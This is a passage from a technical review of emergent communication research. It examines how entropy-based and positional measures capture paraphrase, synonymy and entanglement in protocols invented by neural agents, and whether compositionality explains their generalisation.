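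Let the distance between two objects be the number of attributes on which they differ. In the toy codes, two objects picked at random, possibly the same one twice, are at distance 1 on average. Among objects whose messages differ in at most one position, the average is 0.67 for the regular code, 0.60 for the synonym code, 0.50 for the free-order code and 1 for the entangled code. Only the entangled code fails, whereas the synonym and free-order codes also scored lower on topsim. But the test is easy to pass, since even the larger entangled code, with 100 colours and 100 shapes, has an average of 1.49 against 1.98 for random pairs.

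Semantic consistency can reveal differences that topsim misses. Ben Zion and colleagues compared the reconstruction and referential games on handwritten digits. Images that shared a message varied 64% less than randomly grouped ones after training on reconstruction, and 31% less after training on the referential game. Topsim was almost the same (0.365 and 0.360). Their attempt to measure spatial meaningfulness in trained networks was inconclusive.

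These properties are compatible with paraphrase, but we can't use them to detect it. For example, a protocol that gives every input its own message is always semantically consistent, whether or not it has paraphrases. To detect paraphrase, we have to look at the mapping from inputs to messages.

### Splitting the entropy of messages

Rearranging the definition of mutual information splits the entropy of a sender's messages into two parts:

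H(M) = I(M;X) + H(M|X)

The total variation in messages is the information they carry about inputs plus the variation that remains once the input is known.

Suppose there are four equally likely meanings and each has two interchangeable messages, which the sender picks with equal probability. Each of the eight messages then has probability 1/8 overall and 1/2 given its meaning. The message entropy is 3 bits, which is the sum of 2 bits of mutual information and 1 bit of conditional entropy. In terms of perplexity, the 8 messages are the product of 4 meanings and 2 messages per meaning.

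A channel with L positions and a vocabulary of |V| symbols carries at most L log₂ |V| bits, so by the same equation, every bit used for paraphrase is unavailable for information about the input. In Chaabouni and colleagues' setting, with 100 possible messages for every input, a perfect protocol can have up to log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of conditional entropy.

However, conditional entropy does not distinguish between varying the wording and varying the content. For example, two senders could each use one-symbol messages to describe the four toy objects. The first always names the colour and has two interchangeable words for each colour. The second has no synonyms, but tosses a coin to decide whether to name the colour or the shape.

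| | Two words for each colour | Colour or shape |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the messages | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Conditional entropy, given the input | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Success rate with one distractor | 83% | 83% |

The numbers are identical for both senders, but only the one with two words for each colour paraphrases in the *same features* sense. The other sometimes names the colour ("red") and sometimes the shape ("circle").

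Grouping the messages separates the two cases. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each input once a message is known:

p(x|m) = p(m|x) p(x) / p(m)

Put two messages in the same group if these probabilities are the same for every input, and let C be the group that a message belongs to. Within a group, the sender's choice of message does not depend on the input, so

H(M|X) = H(C|X) + H(M|C)

H(C|X) measures variation in what the sender conveys, and H(M|C) measures variation in how it conveys it. The sender with two words for each colour has an H(C|X) of 0 bits and an H(M|C) of 1 bit. The sender that names either attribute has an H(C|X) of 1 bit and an H(M|C) of 0 bits. In trained networks, two messages will rarely have exactly the same probabilities, so the experimenter has to decide how close the probabilities must be for the messages to count as paraphrases.

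### How the program draws messages

Greedy decoding sets H(M|X) to 0 regardless of what the sender has learned. The sampling method also affects the value. Suppose a sender gives one message a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. Sampling from these probabilities gives a conditional entropy of 0.72 bits. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one favours the likelier message and lowers the entropy to 0.32 bits. A report that a protocol has no paraphrases therefore means little unless the researchers say how they drew the messages.

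Counting the distinct messages in a sample is also misleading when a sender can produce a vast number of them, because ten samples per input can never show more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of variation. Averaging −log₂ p(m|x) over sampled messages gives a better estimate of H(M|X), without this limit. Here p(m|x) is the product of the probabilities that the network computes for the message's symbols, each given the input and the symbols before it.

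### A fuller test for paraphrase

A convincing test would combine three checks:

1. Sample many messages for each input from the sender's own probabilities, and calculate H(M|X).
2. Give each message to the receiver and check that it responds in the same way.
3. Work out which features each message conveys, and compare them.

Receiver agreement can be high even for messages with different meanings if the game is easy. Suppose objects have a colour, a shape and a size, with ten values each, and the receiver has to tell the target from one random distractor. One message gives the target's colour and shape, and another gives its colour and size. Either message leaves the receiver guessing only if the distractor shares both named attributes with the target, which happens less than 1% of the time. Each message therefore succeeds about 99.5% of the time, and the receiver nearly always makes the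 same choice with either.

Harder line-ups reveal the difference between a message about colour and shape and one about colour and size. If the distractor differs from the target only in size, the receiver has to guess with the first message but can still pick the target with the second. An experimenter can build such distractors for each attribute and see which ones make each message fail. In the reconstruction game, the experimenter can compare the receiver's output for each attribute.

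The experimenter should also shuffle the messages among inputs, as Kharitonov and colleagues did, to confirm that the receiver uses them at all. The features also matter on the sender's side, because a receiver may ignore a distinction that the sender makes reliably. The groups C capture such distinctions.

The test is much harder with photographs like those Havrylov and Titov used, because there is no list of attributes from which to build the line-ups.

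### Four measures of variation

Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, introduced measures of four kinds of variation found in human languages. They wanted to test whether protocols that score low on standard compositionality measures are really compositional codes with variation.

All four measures start from the same table, which records how often each symbol appears in each position when a given value is present. The table is used to calculate the entropy H(s_j|v), the uncertainty about the symbol in position j once the value v is known. If position 1 always expresses colour and red is always *a*, then H(s₁|red) is 0. In a position that expresses something else, the symbol still varies when the colour is known, so the entropy is higher. Low entropy therefore suggests that a position encodes the value.

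**Synonymy** takes the position with the lowest entropy for each value, then averages over values and attributes:

synonymy = mean_A mean_v min_j H(s_j|v) / log |V|

Here A is an attribute, v is one of its values, and |V| is the vocabulary size. Dividing by log |V| keeps the score between 0 and 1.

**Homonymy** reverses the question and asks how uncertain the value is once the symbol is known:

homonymy = mean_A mean_c min_j H(A | s_j = c) / log n_A

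where c is a symbol and n_A is the number of values that attribute A has.

**Word-order freedom** averages over values before it looks for the best position:

F_A(j) = mean_v H(s_j|v)

freedom = mean_A min_j F_A(j) / log |V|

If an attribute always appears in the same position, F_A is low at that position. If the attribute's position changes from message to message, F_A is fairly high at every position.

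**Entanglement** compares these averages for every pair of attributes A and B:

entanglement = 1 − mean_(A,B) [max_j |F_A(j) − F_B(j)| / max_j {F_A(j), F_B(j)}]

The denominator is the highest value that either attribute reaches in any position. If two attributes have low entropy in the same positions, the differences are small and entanglement is near 1.

Conklin and Smith tested the measures on two artificial languages. A perfectly regular language scored 0 on synonymy, freedom and entanglement, and 0.12 on homonymy. A random language scored 0.99 or 1 on all four measures.

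*Information Structure in Mappings* explains why word order is measured through the entropy of symbols rather than the probability of each position given an attribute. Every message has a symbol in every position and a value for every attribute, so that probability is always uniform and cannot measure word order.

### The four measures on small codes

The measures work less well on codes between these extremes. The table below applies them to the four toy codes and two new ones. In the free-choice code, the sender always puts colour first and shape second, but picks *a* or *e* at random for red, whatever the shape. In the filler code, the sender uses the regular code and adds a randomly chosen third symbol, *x* or *y*. The homonymy calculation skips positions where a symbol never occurs.

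| Code | H(M\|X) | Synonymy | Freedom | Entanglement | Homonymy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Synonym | 0 bits | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Free-choice | 0.5 bits | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Filler | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Free-order | 0 bits | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Entangled | 0 bits | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

The synonymy score does not measure paraphrase of whole messages. In the synonym code, the entropy for red is 1 bit in both positions, because red appears with *a* or *e* in first position and *c* or *d* in second. The other three values each have a position with no uncertainty, so the average over the four values is 0.25 bits, and dividing by log₂ 5 gives 0.11. Yet each input has only one message, so H(M|X) is 0. The free-choice code has the same synonymy score, although its sender can describe a red circle in two ways. The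 filler code has two messages for every input but a synonymy of 0, because the first two positions are perfectly regular and variation in the third does not affect the minimum.

The score can also be positive when there are no synonyms. In the free-order code, *b* is the only symbol for blue, but it comes first in *bc* and second in *db*. Each position can therefore hold either of two symbols when the object is blue, and the measure counts this as synonymy.

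Freedom and synonymy coincide in every row. Both use the same entropies, and the only difference is the order of two steps. Synonymy finds the best position for each value and then averages, while freedom averages and then finds the best position. It follows that freedom can never be lower than synonymy, and that they are equal whenever one position is best for every value of an attribute. The free-order code illustrates this:

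| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Blue | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

The average of the last column and the lowest average in the bottom row are both 0.5 bits. The numbers for shape are the same with the positions swapped. Dividing by log₂ 4 gives 0.25 for both synonymy and freedom. The two measures differ if, for example, red always comes first and blue always comes last, which makes the messages *ac*, *ad*, *cb* and *db*. Freedom is then 0.375, while synonymy remains 0.25. In Conklin and Smith's trained networks, the average scores for the two measures were within 0.03 of each other at every network size, so using both adds little evidence.

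Larger codes have the same problem. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, a code with four synonyms for every value has 16 messages for each object, which gives 4 bits of conditional entropy and a synonymy of 0.21. A code with no synonyms whose sender puts colour and shape in random order has only two messages for each object, but its synonymy is 0.57.

The entanglement measure doesn't detect the entanglement in the toy code, where the first symbol depends on colour and shape together. Knowing either attribute alone doesn't reduce the uncertainty about that symbol, so the position appears to encode neither. The second position encodes only shape, so the code scores 0. The measure does detect positions that two attributes each partly determine on their own, as in the free-order code.

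The regular code scores above 0 on homonymy, even though each of its symbols has only one meaning. The formula averages over every combination of symbol and attribute, including the pairing of *c* with colour. Since *c* means circle, it leaves the colour completely uncertain, which raises the score. By contrast, a code with the messages *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* scores 0, even though *a* means red in first position and circle in second. The measure therefore suits protocols that reuse the same symbols in every position, as Conklin and Smith's regular reference language did.

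Finding the meaningful units before measuring variation can avoid the dependence on positions. The algorithm in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* calculates the mutual information between every string of symbols and every combination of values. It records the pair with the highest score, removes its occurrences from the data, and repeats. This produces a dictionary that shows how many forms each meaning has, wherever they occur in the message. In tests on artificial languages, the algorithm usually found the right morphemes but sometimes added or left out a symbol or a value. It did worst with small samples, overlapping strings and non-compositional codes. It also needs a list of the values in each input, and like the four measures, it can only find variation that the decoding method allows.

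### Entropy minimisation

Kharitonov and colleagues reported that invented protocols are nearly as simple as the task allows, a tendency they call entropy minimisation. This is compatible with the claim that networks paraphrase freely, because the two findings concern different terms in the equation.

Their argument rests on a chain of inequalities. Let X be the sender's input, R what the receiver already knows, and Y the correct answer. For a sender that always gives the same message for the same input,

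H(X) ≥ H(M) ≥ H(M|R) ≥ H(Y|R)

The last step holds when the receiver answers correctly, because the message must then supply all the information the receiver lacks. H(M) can therefore range from that amount to all the information the sender has. In the number-guessing game, H(M) stayed close to the lower limit unless the receiver already knew the whole number and ignored the messages.

Kharitonov and colleagues found the same in a game with pictures of two handwritten digits side by side. They sorted the 100 possible digit pairs into between 2 and 100 equal classes, and the receiver had to name the class. The sender had 1,024 symbols, enough for 10 bits, but H(M) was usually close to its minimum, the logarithm of the number of classes.

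Because decoding was greedy, H(M|X) was 0 and H(M) equalled I(M;X). The entropy minimisation result therefore concerns how much information the messages carry about the input.

But the result does bear on paraphrase in the *same action* sense. If the receiver can always work out the class Y from the message, then

H(M) = H(Y) + H(M|Y)

The variation among messages for pictures of the same class equals the amount by which H(M) exceeds its minimum, H(Y). With ten classes, H(Y) is 3.3 bits, so a sender that used all 1,024 symbols equally often would have 6.7 bits of such variation. The networks had far less, and mostly used the same symbols for pictures that called for the same answer.

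H(M) fell during training if it started above the minimum and rose if it started below, so the low entropy did not simply depend on where the networks started. Kharitonov and colleagues suggest that it is hard for two networks to stay coordinated on a complicated code. In another experiment, they shuffled all the labels in the training data, so that the networks could succeed only by memorising every picture. Networks connected by a continuous channel did this almost perfectly within 150 passes through the data. Networks trained with Gumbel-softmax at a temperature of 1 were still well below 20% accuracy after 200 passes, which fits the idea that a discrete channel limits how much information gets through.

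They also varied the sender's entropy bonus. With REINFORCE, a larger bonus raised H(M) only slightly. However, greedy decoding removes the variation that the bonus encourages, so this experiment could not show the bonus's main effect on paraphrase.

In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) trained hundreds of pairs of networks with different settings and used their messages to pretrain a language model. They measured how well the model learned human languages from a small amount of text. Protocols that were more useful for pretraining tended to have higher entropy. For a given level of usefulness, however, both invented and human languages had close to the lowest entropy observed, while artificial languages generated from rules often had higher entropy. Boldt and Mortensen regard this as support for entropy minimisation.

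However, their measure is the entropy of single symbols, which does not separate information from paraphrase. In a regular code for 100 colours and 100 shapes, the entropy of a randomly chosen symbol is 7.6 bits. Giving every value two interchangeable symbols raises it to 8.6 bits, and so does doubling the number of colours and shapes.

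## Protocols that generalise but score low on compositionality

In 2020, Chaabouni and colleagues found almost no relation between a protocol's compositionality score and how well it generalised. Protocols with higher scores would be expected to generalise better, because agents should be able to describe combinations they have never seen if each symbol has a fixed meaning. Researchers have suggested that networks may not need composition to generalise, that the protocols may be compositional but contain variation that lowers their scores, or that the tests of generalisation may have been too easy for composition to matter.

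### Generalisation in the reconstruction game

Chaabouni and colleagues found that networks generalise well when there are enough possible inputs. Accuracy on new combinations rose with the number of possible inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Accuracy was 0 for two attributes of ten values each, even with small networks, but averaged 92.7% for two attributes of 100 values each in one typical setting.

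Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether this was just an effect of more training data by drawing 10,000 inputs from spaces of different sizes. With 200 values per attribute instead of 100, each colour appeared in training with only about 45 of the 200 shapes, and accuracy on new combinations fell to 22.8%. So to generalise well, the networks needed to see each value combined with a large share of the other attribute's values. Chaabouni and colleagues warn that some earlier reports of networks failing to generalise came from very small input spaces.

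They then looked at 141 settings of input size, vocabulary size and message length. For each setting, they correlated accuracy on new combinations with topsim, posdis and bosdis. Only four settings had a significant correlation for any measure. In total, seven of the 423 tests were significant, where chance alone would produce about four.

The lack of a significant correlation between compositionality and generalisation is weaker evidence than it seems. Most settings had ten runs, and a rank correlation over ten runs has to be close to 0.8 to be significant at the 1% level used. The tests could easily have missed moderate correlations. In the larger settings, accuracy was also close to its ceiling, so there was little variation between runs to explain.

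Chaabouni and colleagues examined a setting with two attributes with 100 values each and three-symbol messages from a vocabulary of 100. Protocols with over 98% accuracy on new combinations had topsim scores from 0.11 to 0.64, posdis from 0.02 to 0.72, and bosdis from 0.03 to 0.40. A high score on these measures is therefore not necessary for generalisation.

A high posdis score does seem nearly sufficient for generalisation. Across all settings, 90% of protocols with posdis above 0.5 had more than 80% accuracy on new combinations. The figure was 50% for bosdis and only 11% for topsim.

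### Two protocols taken apart

Chaabouni and colleagues examined two protocols from this setting that both generalised with over 99% accuracy, one with a posdis of 0.70 and the other with 0.05. They shuffled the symbols in some positions across all the messages, gave the damaged messages to the receiver, and recorded how often it still got each attribute right. Guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

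| Damage to the messages | Posdis 0.70: first attribute | Posdis 0.70: second attribute | Posdis 0.05: first attribute | Posdis 0.05: second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only position 1 intact | 1% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Only position 2 intact | 1% | 68% | 4% | 4% |
| Only position 3 intact | 89% | 1% | 8% | 5% |
| Only position 1 shuffled | 89% | 69% | 31% | 18% |
| Only position 2 shuffled | 100% | 3% | 30% | 25% |
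| Only position 3 shuffled | 1% | 100% | 15% | 20% |

The first protocol is easy to interpret. With some exceptions, its third symbol encodes the first attribute and its second symbol encodes the second. Each attribute has 100 values, but the sender uses only 98 different symbols in the third position and 96 in the second, so some symbols are ambiguous. The first symbol resolves the ambiguity. Chaabouni and colleagues compare this to ambiguous words in natural languages, which listeners usually understand from the rest of the phrase. This homonymy lowers the protocol's score, although its structure is otherwise clear.

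In the second protocol, no position names either attribute, and damage to any position harms both. Chaabouni and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each position and each attribute, and all six values were between 1.7 and 2.2. By a rough calculation, an arbitrary code would give less than 1, so the symbols are not arbitrary. Each symbol narrows down both attributes somewhat, as if it meant "one of these colours and one of these shapes", and the receiver has to combine three such clues. Ordinary synonyms or ambiguous words would not produce this pattern.

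### Teaching the protocols to new receivers

Compositionality scores predict how easily new agents can learn a protocol. Chaabouni and colleagues took senders whose protocols had generalised with at least 80% accuracy, froze them, and trained new receivers on their messages. They measured how quickly each receiver learned and how well it then generalised to new combinations.

With three-symbol messages, posdis had a correlation of 0.87 with learning speed and 0.80 with generalisation for new receivers identical to the original. For receivers with a tenth as many hidden units, the figures were 0.71 and 0.55. For a simpler type of network that reads all the symbols at once, they were 0.35 and 0.50. Topsim and bosdis gave almost the same results. With twelve-symbol messages, the correlations were much weaker, and many were not significant.

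By contrast, the same scores barely predicted how well the original pairs generalised. A plausible reason is that the original sender and receiver trained together, so the sender could adapt its messages to whatever that receiver understood, whereas a new receiver has to learn a finished code. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that the need to generalise is not enough to produce composition, but that a compositional protocol that arises by chance is more likely to survive and spread.

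### Codes built by hand

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, argue that the benefits of a compositional code depend on the task. They wrote two codes by hand and trained only the receiver. Each input had two attributes, each with 31 numbered values. In the regular code, the message was the two numbers unchanged. In the entangled code, it was their difference and their sum, with 31 added or subtracted when necessary to stay in range. For the values 20 and 15, the difference is 5 and the sum is 35, which becomes 4, so the message is "5 4". The receiver needs both symbols to work out either value.

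The receiver had to output the two original values in one task, their difference and sum in another, and a different mixture of the two values in a third.

| Required output | Epochs to learn, regular code | Epochs to learn, entangled code | Accuracy on new inputs, regular code | Accuracy on new inputs, entangled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 5.3 | 20.1 | 97% | 8% |
| Difference and sum | 20.1 | 5.5 | 6% | 97% |
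| Another mixture | 30.0 | 26.6 | 0% | 0% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The figures are for LSTM receivers, and another type of recurrent network produced the same pattern.

In a second experiment, the receiver had to find a point in a circle from its two coordinates. Rotating the coordinate grid by 45 degrees made each symbol depend on both of the original coordinates, but the receiver learned and generalised equally well. The last layer of a typical network can undo a rotation as easily as leave the coordinates unchanged. Kharitonov and Baroni suggest this could also matter in games where the inputs are continuous image vectors. They conclude that researchers should perhaps aim directly for properties such as fast learning and generalisation instead of compositionality.

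For the task about differences and sums, the entangled code is the regular one, which again shows that regularity depends on the chosen features. But the result offers less support for the view that networks can generalise without composition. On the first task, where the receiver has to output the original values as in Chaabouni and colleagues' game, the entangled code reached only 8% on new inputs. The low-scoring protocols in that game reached over 98%, so they probably had more usable structure than this entangled code. The comparison isn't exact, because Kharitonov and Baroni had only 961 possible inputs and small input spaces also make generalisation harder.

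### Photographs and larger line-ups

In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) used more realistic conditions, with 1.4 million photographs from ImageNet, 200,000 pictures of celebrities from CelebA, and up to 1,024 candidates in a line-up. Messages had ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which allows about ten trillion messages.

Training on larger line-ups improved generalisation. On new ImageNet photographs with 1,024 candidates, pairs trained with 64 candidates reached 87.4% accuracy and pairs trained with 1,024 reached 96.1%. Topsim showed no consistent change. Its correlation with accuracy on new pictures was 0.09 for ImageNet and 0.08 for CelebA, neither significant. For CelebA, topsim calculated from 40 attributes labelled by people, such as glasses and blond hair, also had no significant correlation with accuracy.

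They offer three possible reasons. The networks may combine features that nobody labelled, such as forehead shape. Topsim's assumptions, including its choice of distances, may not suit realistic pictures. Or the senders may use synonyms, because so many messages are available. Only the synonym explanation involves hidden variation. They did not test which explanation was right.

Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues had more success with a measure that ignores the form of the messages. They froze the senders and trained new receivers on other tasks, such as reconstructing a picture or identifying the person in it. Performance on each task correlated with the original sender-receiver pairs' generalisation at more than 0.90. The reconstructed faces mostly had the right gender, make-up and hair colour, but not the right smile. This measures how much useful information the messages contain, but gives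 little evidence of whether they have parts.

### The case for hidden variation

Conklin and Smith argue in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* that these protocols are compositional but irregular. The inputs in their reconstruction game were simple sentences such as "Ollie loves Osgood", built from 25 subjects, 25 verbs and 25 objects, for 15,625 possible sentences. Messages had up to six characters from an alphabet of 26. This allows about 309 million six-character messages, or nearly 20,000 for each sentence, which left plenty of room for variation.

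They trained 20 pairs of networks at each of three sizes (250, 500 and 800 hidden units) and tested them on two sets of held-out sentences. One was a random 10% of all sentences. The other, with 20% of the sentences, was harder because an algorithm chose it so that its combinations of words differed as much as possible from those in training, though the words themselves had appeared there. The table also gives the scores of a perfectly regular code and a random one.

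| | Small | Medium | Large | Regular code | Random code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random held-out set | 97.5% | 97.7% | 97.5% | | |
| Accuracy, harder held-out set | 72.9% | 82.1% | 81.3% | | |
| Synonymy | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Word-order freedom | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Entanglement | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Homonymy | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
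| Topsim | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Posdis | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0 |

Their version of topsim gives even a perfectly regular code only 0.62, so the small networks reached about a third of the attainable score.

Larger networks developed more varied protocols. Network size correlated with synonymy at 0.67 and with the other three kinds of variation at 0.68 or 0.69. It correlated negatively with topsim (−0.63) and posdis (−0.71), but had no significant relation to accuracy on the harder set. Conklin and Smith infer that topsim and posdis really measure regularity, and that a protocol can generalise well without being very regular.

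Conklin and Smith also followed the networks through training, fitting regressions to 100 epochs at a time and allowing for differences between runs. Early on, the more regular protocols generalised better, but this relationship later faded. They conclude that a protocol needs a certain amount of regularity to generalise, and that any more makes little difference. This would explain why Chaabouni and colleagues, who looked only at finished protocols, found no correlation.

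Two details in the results fit this account poorly. First, the small networks were far from perfect on the harder set when the relationship faded. The reported margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points in their accuracy between runs, and regularity did not explain these differences. Second, the large networks reached 81% on the harder set although they hardly became more regular as they learned. From the least regular point early in training to the point of best generalisation, their synonymy and word-order freedom each fell by 0.01, with a margin of error of 0.03.

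The early relationship may also arise because receivers learn regular protocols faster, as Chaabouni and colleagues found with frozen senders. *Information Structure in Mappings*, the 2025 thesis in which Conklin reprinted the study, acknowledges this possibility but considers it less likely because the receiver has to learn a code that keeps changing. The two explanations are compatible, however, and neither the regressions nor the final scores can distinguish between them.

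### Does generalisation prove composition?

Conklin and Smith treat a protocol's ability to generalise as the sign that it is compositional, which assumes what is in dispute. Under this rule, no experiment could find a protocol that generalises without being compositional, yet Chaabouni and colleagues report finding such protocols.

Conklin and Smith's reason for the rule is that their receivers understood thousands of new messages, which they could not have done if each message were an arbitrary label for a whole input. This rules out arbitrary labels, but not every other alternative. No symbol in Kharitonov and Baroni's entangled code stands for a value, but the code follows exact arithmetic, so a receiver that had learned the arithmetic could understand every new message. The protocol with a posdis of 0.05 also generalises, although each of its symbols gives partial information about both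 attributes.

Part of the disagreement is about what "compositional" means. Because of the triviality objection, Kharitonov and Baroni use a narrower definition than the standard one. Under their definition, each symbol refers to one value regardless of the symbols around it. Good generalisation is strong evidence of composition if composition only means that some rule connects messages to meanings, but much weaker evidence if it means that the parts of a message have their own meanings.

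The best support for hidden variation therefore comes from evidence that doesn't depend on generalisation. Conklin and Smith provide some by plotting where the most variable of the small networks' protocols encoded each part of the sentence. Verbs tended to come at the start of the message, subjects in the middle and objects at the end, so the protocol had a recognisable word order. This is direct evidence of structure, but only for a small network, and the large networks had much higher entanglement scores.

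Residual entropy offers another way to check whether synonyms explain the low compositionality scores, because synonyms do not raise it. If the protocols were regular codes with many synonyms, their residual entropy should be close to that of a regular code. In *Information Structure in Mappings*, the regular code scores 0.06 and the random code 0.63. The small, medium and large networks average 0.30, 0.38 and 0.47, which is 42%, 56% and 72% of the way from regular to random. Synonyms alone therefore cannot explain the low scores. Some mixture of free order, homonymy and entanglement must account for the rest, and of these only entanglement raises doubts about whether the messages have separate parts.

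Some of the apparent variation may come from the measures. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) uses the same four measures and notes that they assume each meaning sits in a single position of the message. But six-character messages leave two characters for each part of the sentence. Suppose a sender writes each of the 25 verbs as a pair of characters, with five options for each character. Every verb then has one unambiguous spelling, but either character alone leaves five possible verbs. The homonymy score for verbs is therefore log 5 / log 25 = 0.5, about what the small networks scored overall.

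*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* gives a reason why invented languages have more synonymy than ambiguity. Training penalises messages with two meanings, because the receiver will sometimes choose the wrong one, but it doesn't penalise an inefficient code with several forms for one meaning. This explanation doesn't depend on the protocol generalising, and it predicts the kind of variation that Conklin and Smith need.

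The 2024 review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* accepts Conklin and Smith's conclusion that compositional structure reliably emerges. It also describes a 2023 study that repeated a human language-learning experiment with neural networks. The networks could eventually learn all the languages, but they generalised better with the more structured ones. This supports the claim that structure helps learners, but the study cannot show that networks invent structured languages, because the networks were learning languages they had not invented.

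### Were the tests too easy?

Auersperger and Pecina (2022) argue in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* that composition has little chance to matter on a random test set. Neural networks do well when test data resemble training data. Composition should help most when a learner has seen something only a few times and must use it in many new contexts.

They repeated the game of Chaabouni and colleagues with two attributes of 100 values and three-symbol messages, but made the value 0 rare. Of the 199 inputs that contain a 0, only (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) appeared in training. The other 196 formed the hard test, and a random 10% of the inputs without a 0 formed the easy test.

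They compared the original type of network with a version that used attention, which lets a network focus on particular parts of its input at each step. They ran each version 20 times.

| | Original networks | Networks with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, easy test | 91% | 98% |
| Accuracy, hard test | 0% | 42% |
| Topsim | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Posdis | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Bosdis | 0.67 | 0.11 |

No run with low posdis or topsim did well on the hard test, and many runs with high scores on these metrics also failed it. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that composition is necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues claim that it is sufficient but not necessary. Results on the hard test clustered near 0%, 50% and 100%, depending on whether the agents could handle the rare value, 0, in neither position, one position or both. When they failed, they consistently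 replaced 0 with the same wrong value.

The experiment shows that a random test can hide large differences, but it is weaker evidence that generalisation requires compositionality. All the successful runs used attention, which Auersperger and Pecina chose because it had helped networks generalise on another benchmark. Attention may have raised both the compositionality scores and the accuracy, without one causing the other.

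The compositionality scores describe only the messages for the 196 hard inputs. One of the two attributes is always 0 in these inputs, so knowing one attribute gives information about the other. As a result, even a perfectly regular code would get a posdis of only about 0.77, and the average of 0.71 for networks with attention is close to that maximum. More importantly, a receiver that cannot interpret a sender's messages about 0 will do badly on the hard test, and low scores on those messages may just reflect the same failure. They do not show that the rest of the protocol lacked structure.

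The receiver can also cause a failure on the hard test. Auersperger and Pecina trained each network alone on a regular code they had written. The original receiver got only 44% on the hard test, even though the code was perfectly systematic. Reducing its hidden layer from 500 units to 100 raised this to 81%. With attention, the receiver got 100%. So we cannot infer from the original networks' 0% in the full game how much structure their protocols had. Auersperger and Pecina acknowledge the objection that one or two examples may be too few for a neural network to learn what a value is.

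The photograph experiments also suggest that pairs of agents with similar scores on ordinary tests can differ in how well they generalise. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues took pairs trained on ImageNet and tested them on celebrity faces without further training. Average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.7%. Two pairs whose accuracy on ImageNet differed by only 0.23 percentage points scored 27.9% and 68.5% on the faces. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues do not report whether the better pair had a more compositional protocol.

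Standard networks may pass harder tests without special architectures. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that such networks can learn to generalise across tasks with a shared compositional structure if the data and the network are large enough. This matches the effect of input size in the 2020 experiments, though the networks in the 2025 paper were not inventing a code. So when a larger network passes a harder test, we cannot assume that its messages have become more regular.

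### Evidence that would separate the explanations

One useful experiment would extend Kharitonov and Baroni's method to codes with variation. Among the hand-made codes for 100 colours and 100 shapes described earlier, a regular code with four synonyms for each value has a topsim of 0.50, and an entangled code has 0.49. Researchers could train the same receiver on each code and test it on new combinations. If the receiver generalised with the synonyms but not with the entangled code, a network protocol with low topsim and good generalisation would be more likely to contain hidden variation. If it generalised with both, generalisation would not be evidence of composition.

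Another test would transplant parts of messages. For a protocol like Conklin and Smith's, an experimenter could copy the characters that seem to encode the subject from one message into another. If the protocol has reusable parts, the receiver should change the subject and keep the verb and object. Swapping two suspected synonyms should not change the receiver's interpretation. Chaabouni and colleagues' shuffling experiment is a cruder version of this test. The protocol with a posdis of 0.70 would probably pass for most values, and the one with 0.05 would probably fail.

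An experimenter could also test the hidden-variation explanation by translating held-out messages about new combinations without the receiver, using a dictionary built from the training messages. The dictionary would allow several forms for each value, and the forms could appear in any order. It would have to be restricted to entries for single values, since a dictionary that could list whole combinations would fit almost any code. If the explanation is right, the dictionary should do nearly as well as the receiver. If it does much worse, the receiver must be relying on something else.

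To find out whether the tests were too easy, researchers would need protocols from a single type of network with a wide range of compositionality scores, computed on all their messages. They could then compare these protocols on random, harder and rare-value test sets. They would also need to train the same receiver on a hand-written regular code, as Auersperger and Pecina did, to see how well it does when the code is not the problem. If low-scoring protocols matched high-scoring ones on the random set but did much worse on the others, the easy-test explanation would be right. If they did as well on every set and also failed the transplant and dictionary tests, that would be good evidence that networks can generalise without composition.

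The answer may differ between protocols. Chaabouni and colleagues analysed two protocols from the same setting that generalised equally well, but only one had a nearly readable dictionary. Average scores over 20 runs would hide that difference, so these tests are most informative when applied to individual protocols.

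## Training conditions that change structure and variation

Researchers have varied training conditions to see what leads networks to invent more structured protocols. A change that raises a compositionality score may have added structure to the protocol, or only reduced variation in a protocol that was already structured. Testing the networks on new combinations and examining their messages can help distinguish the two cases.

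### Why some bias is necessary

Rewarding networks only for success does not favour a compositional code over any other unambiguous one, and compositional codes are rare. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, count the codes for four objects and four messages. Of the 256 possible codes, 24 give every object its own message, and 8 of those are compositional for colour and shape. With eight colours, eight shapes and 64 messages, their formulas give about 3 billion compositional codes among roughly 10⁸⁹ unambiguous ones.

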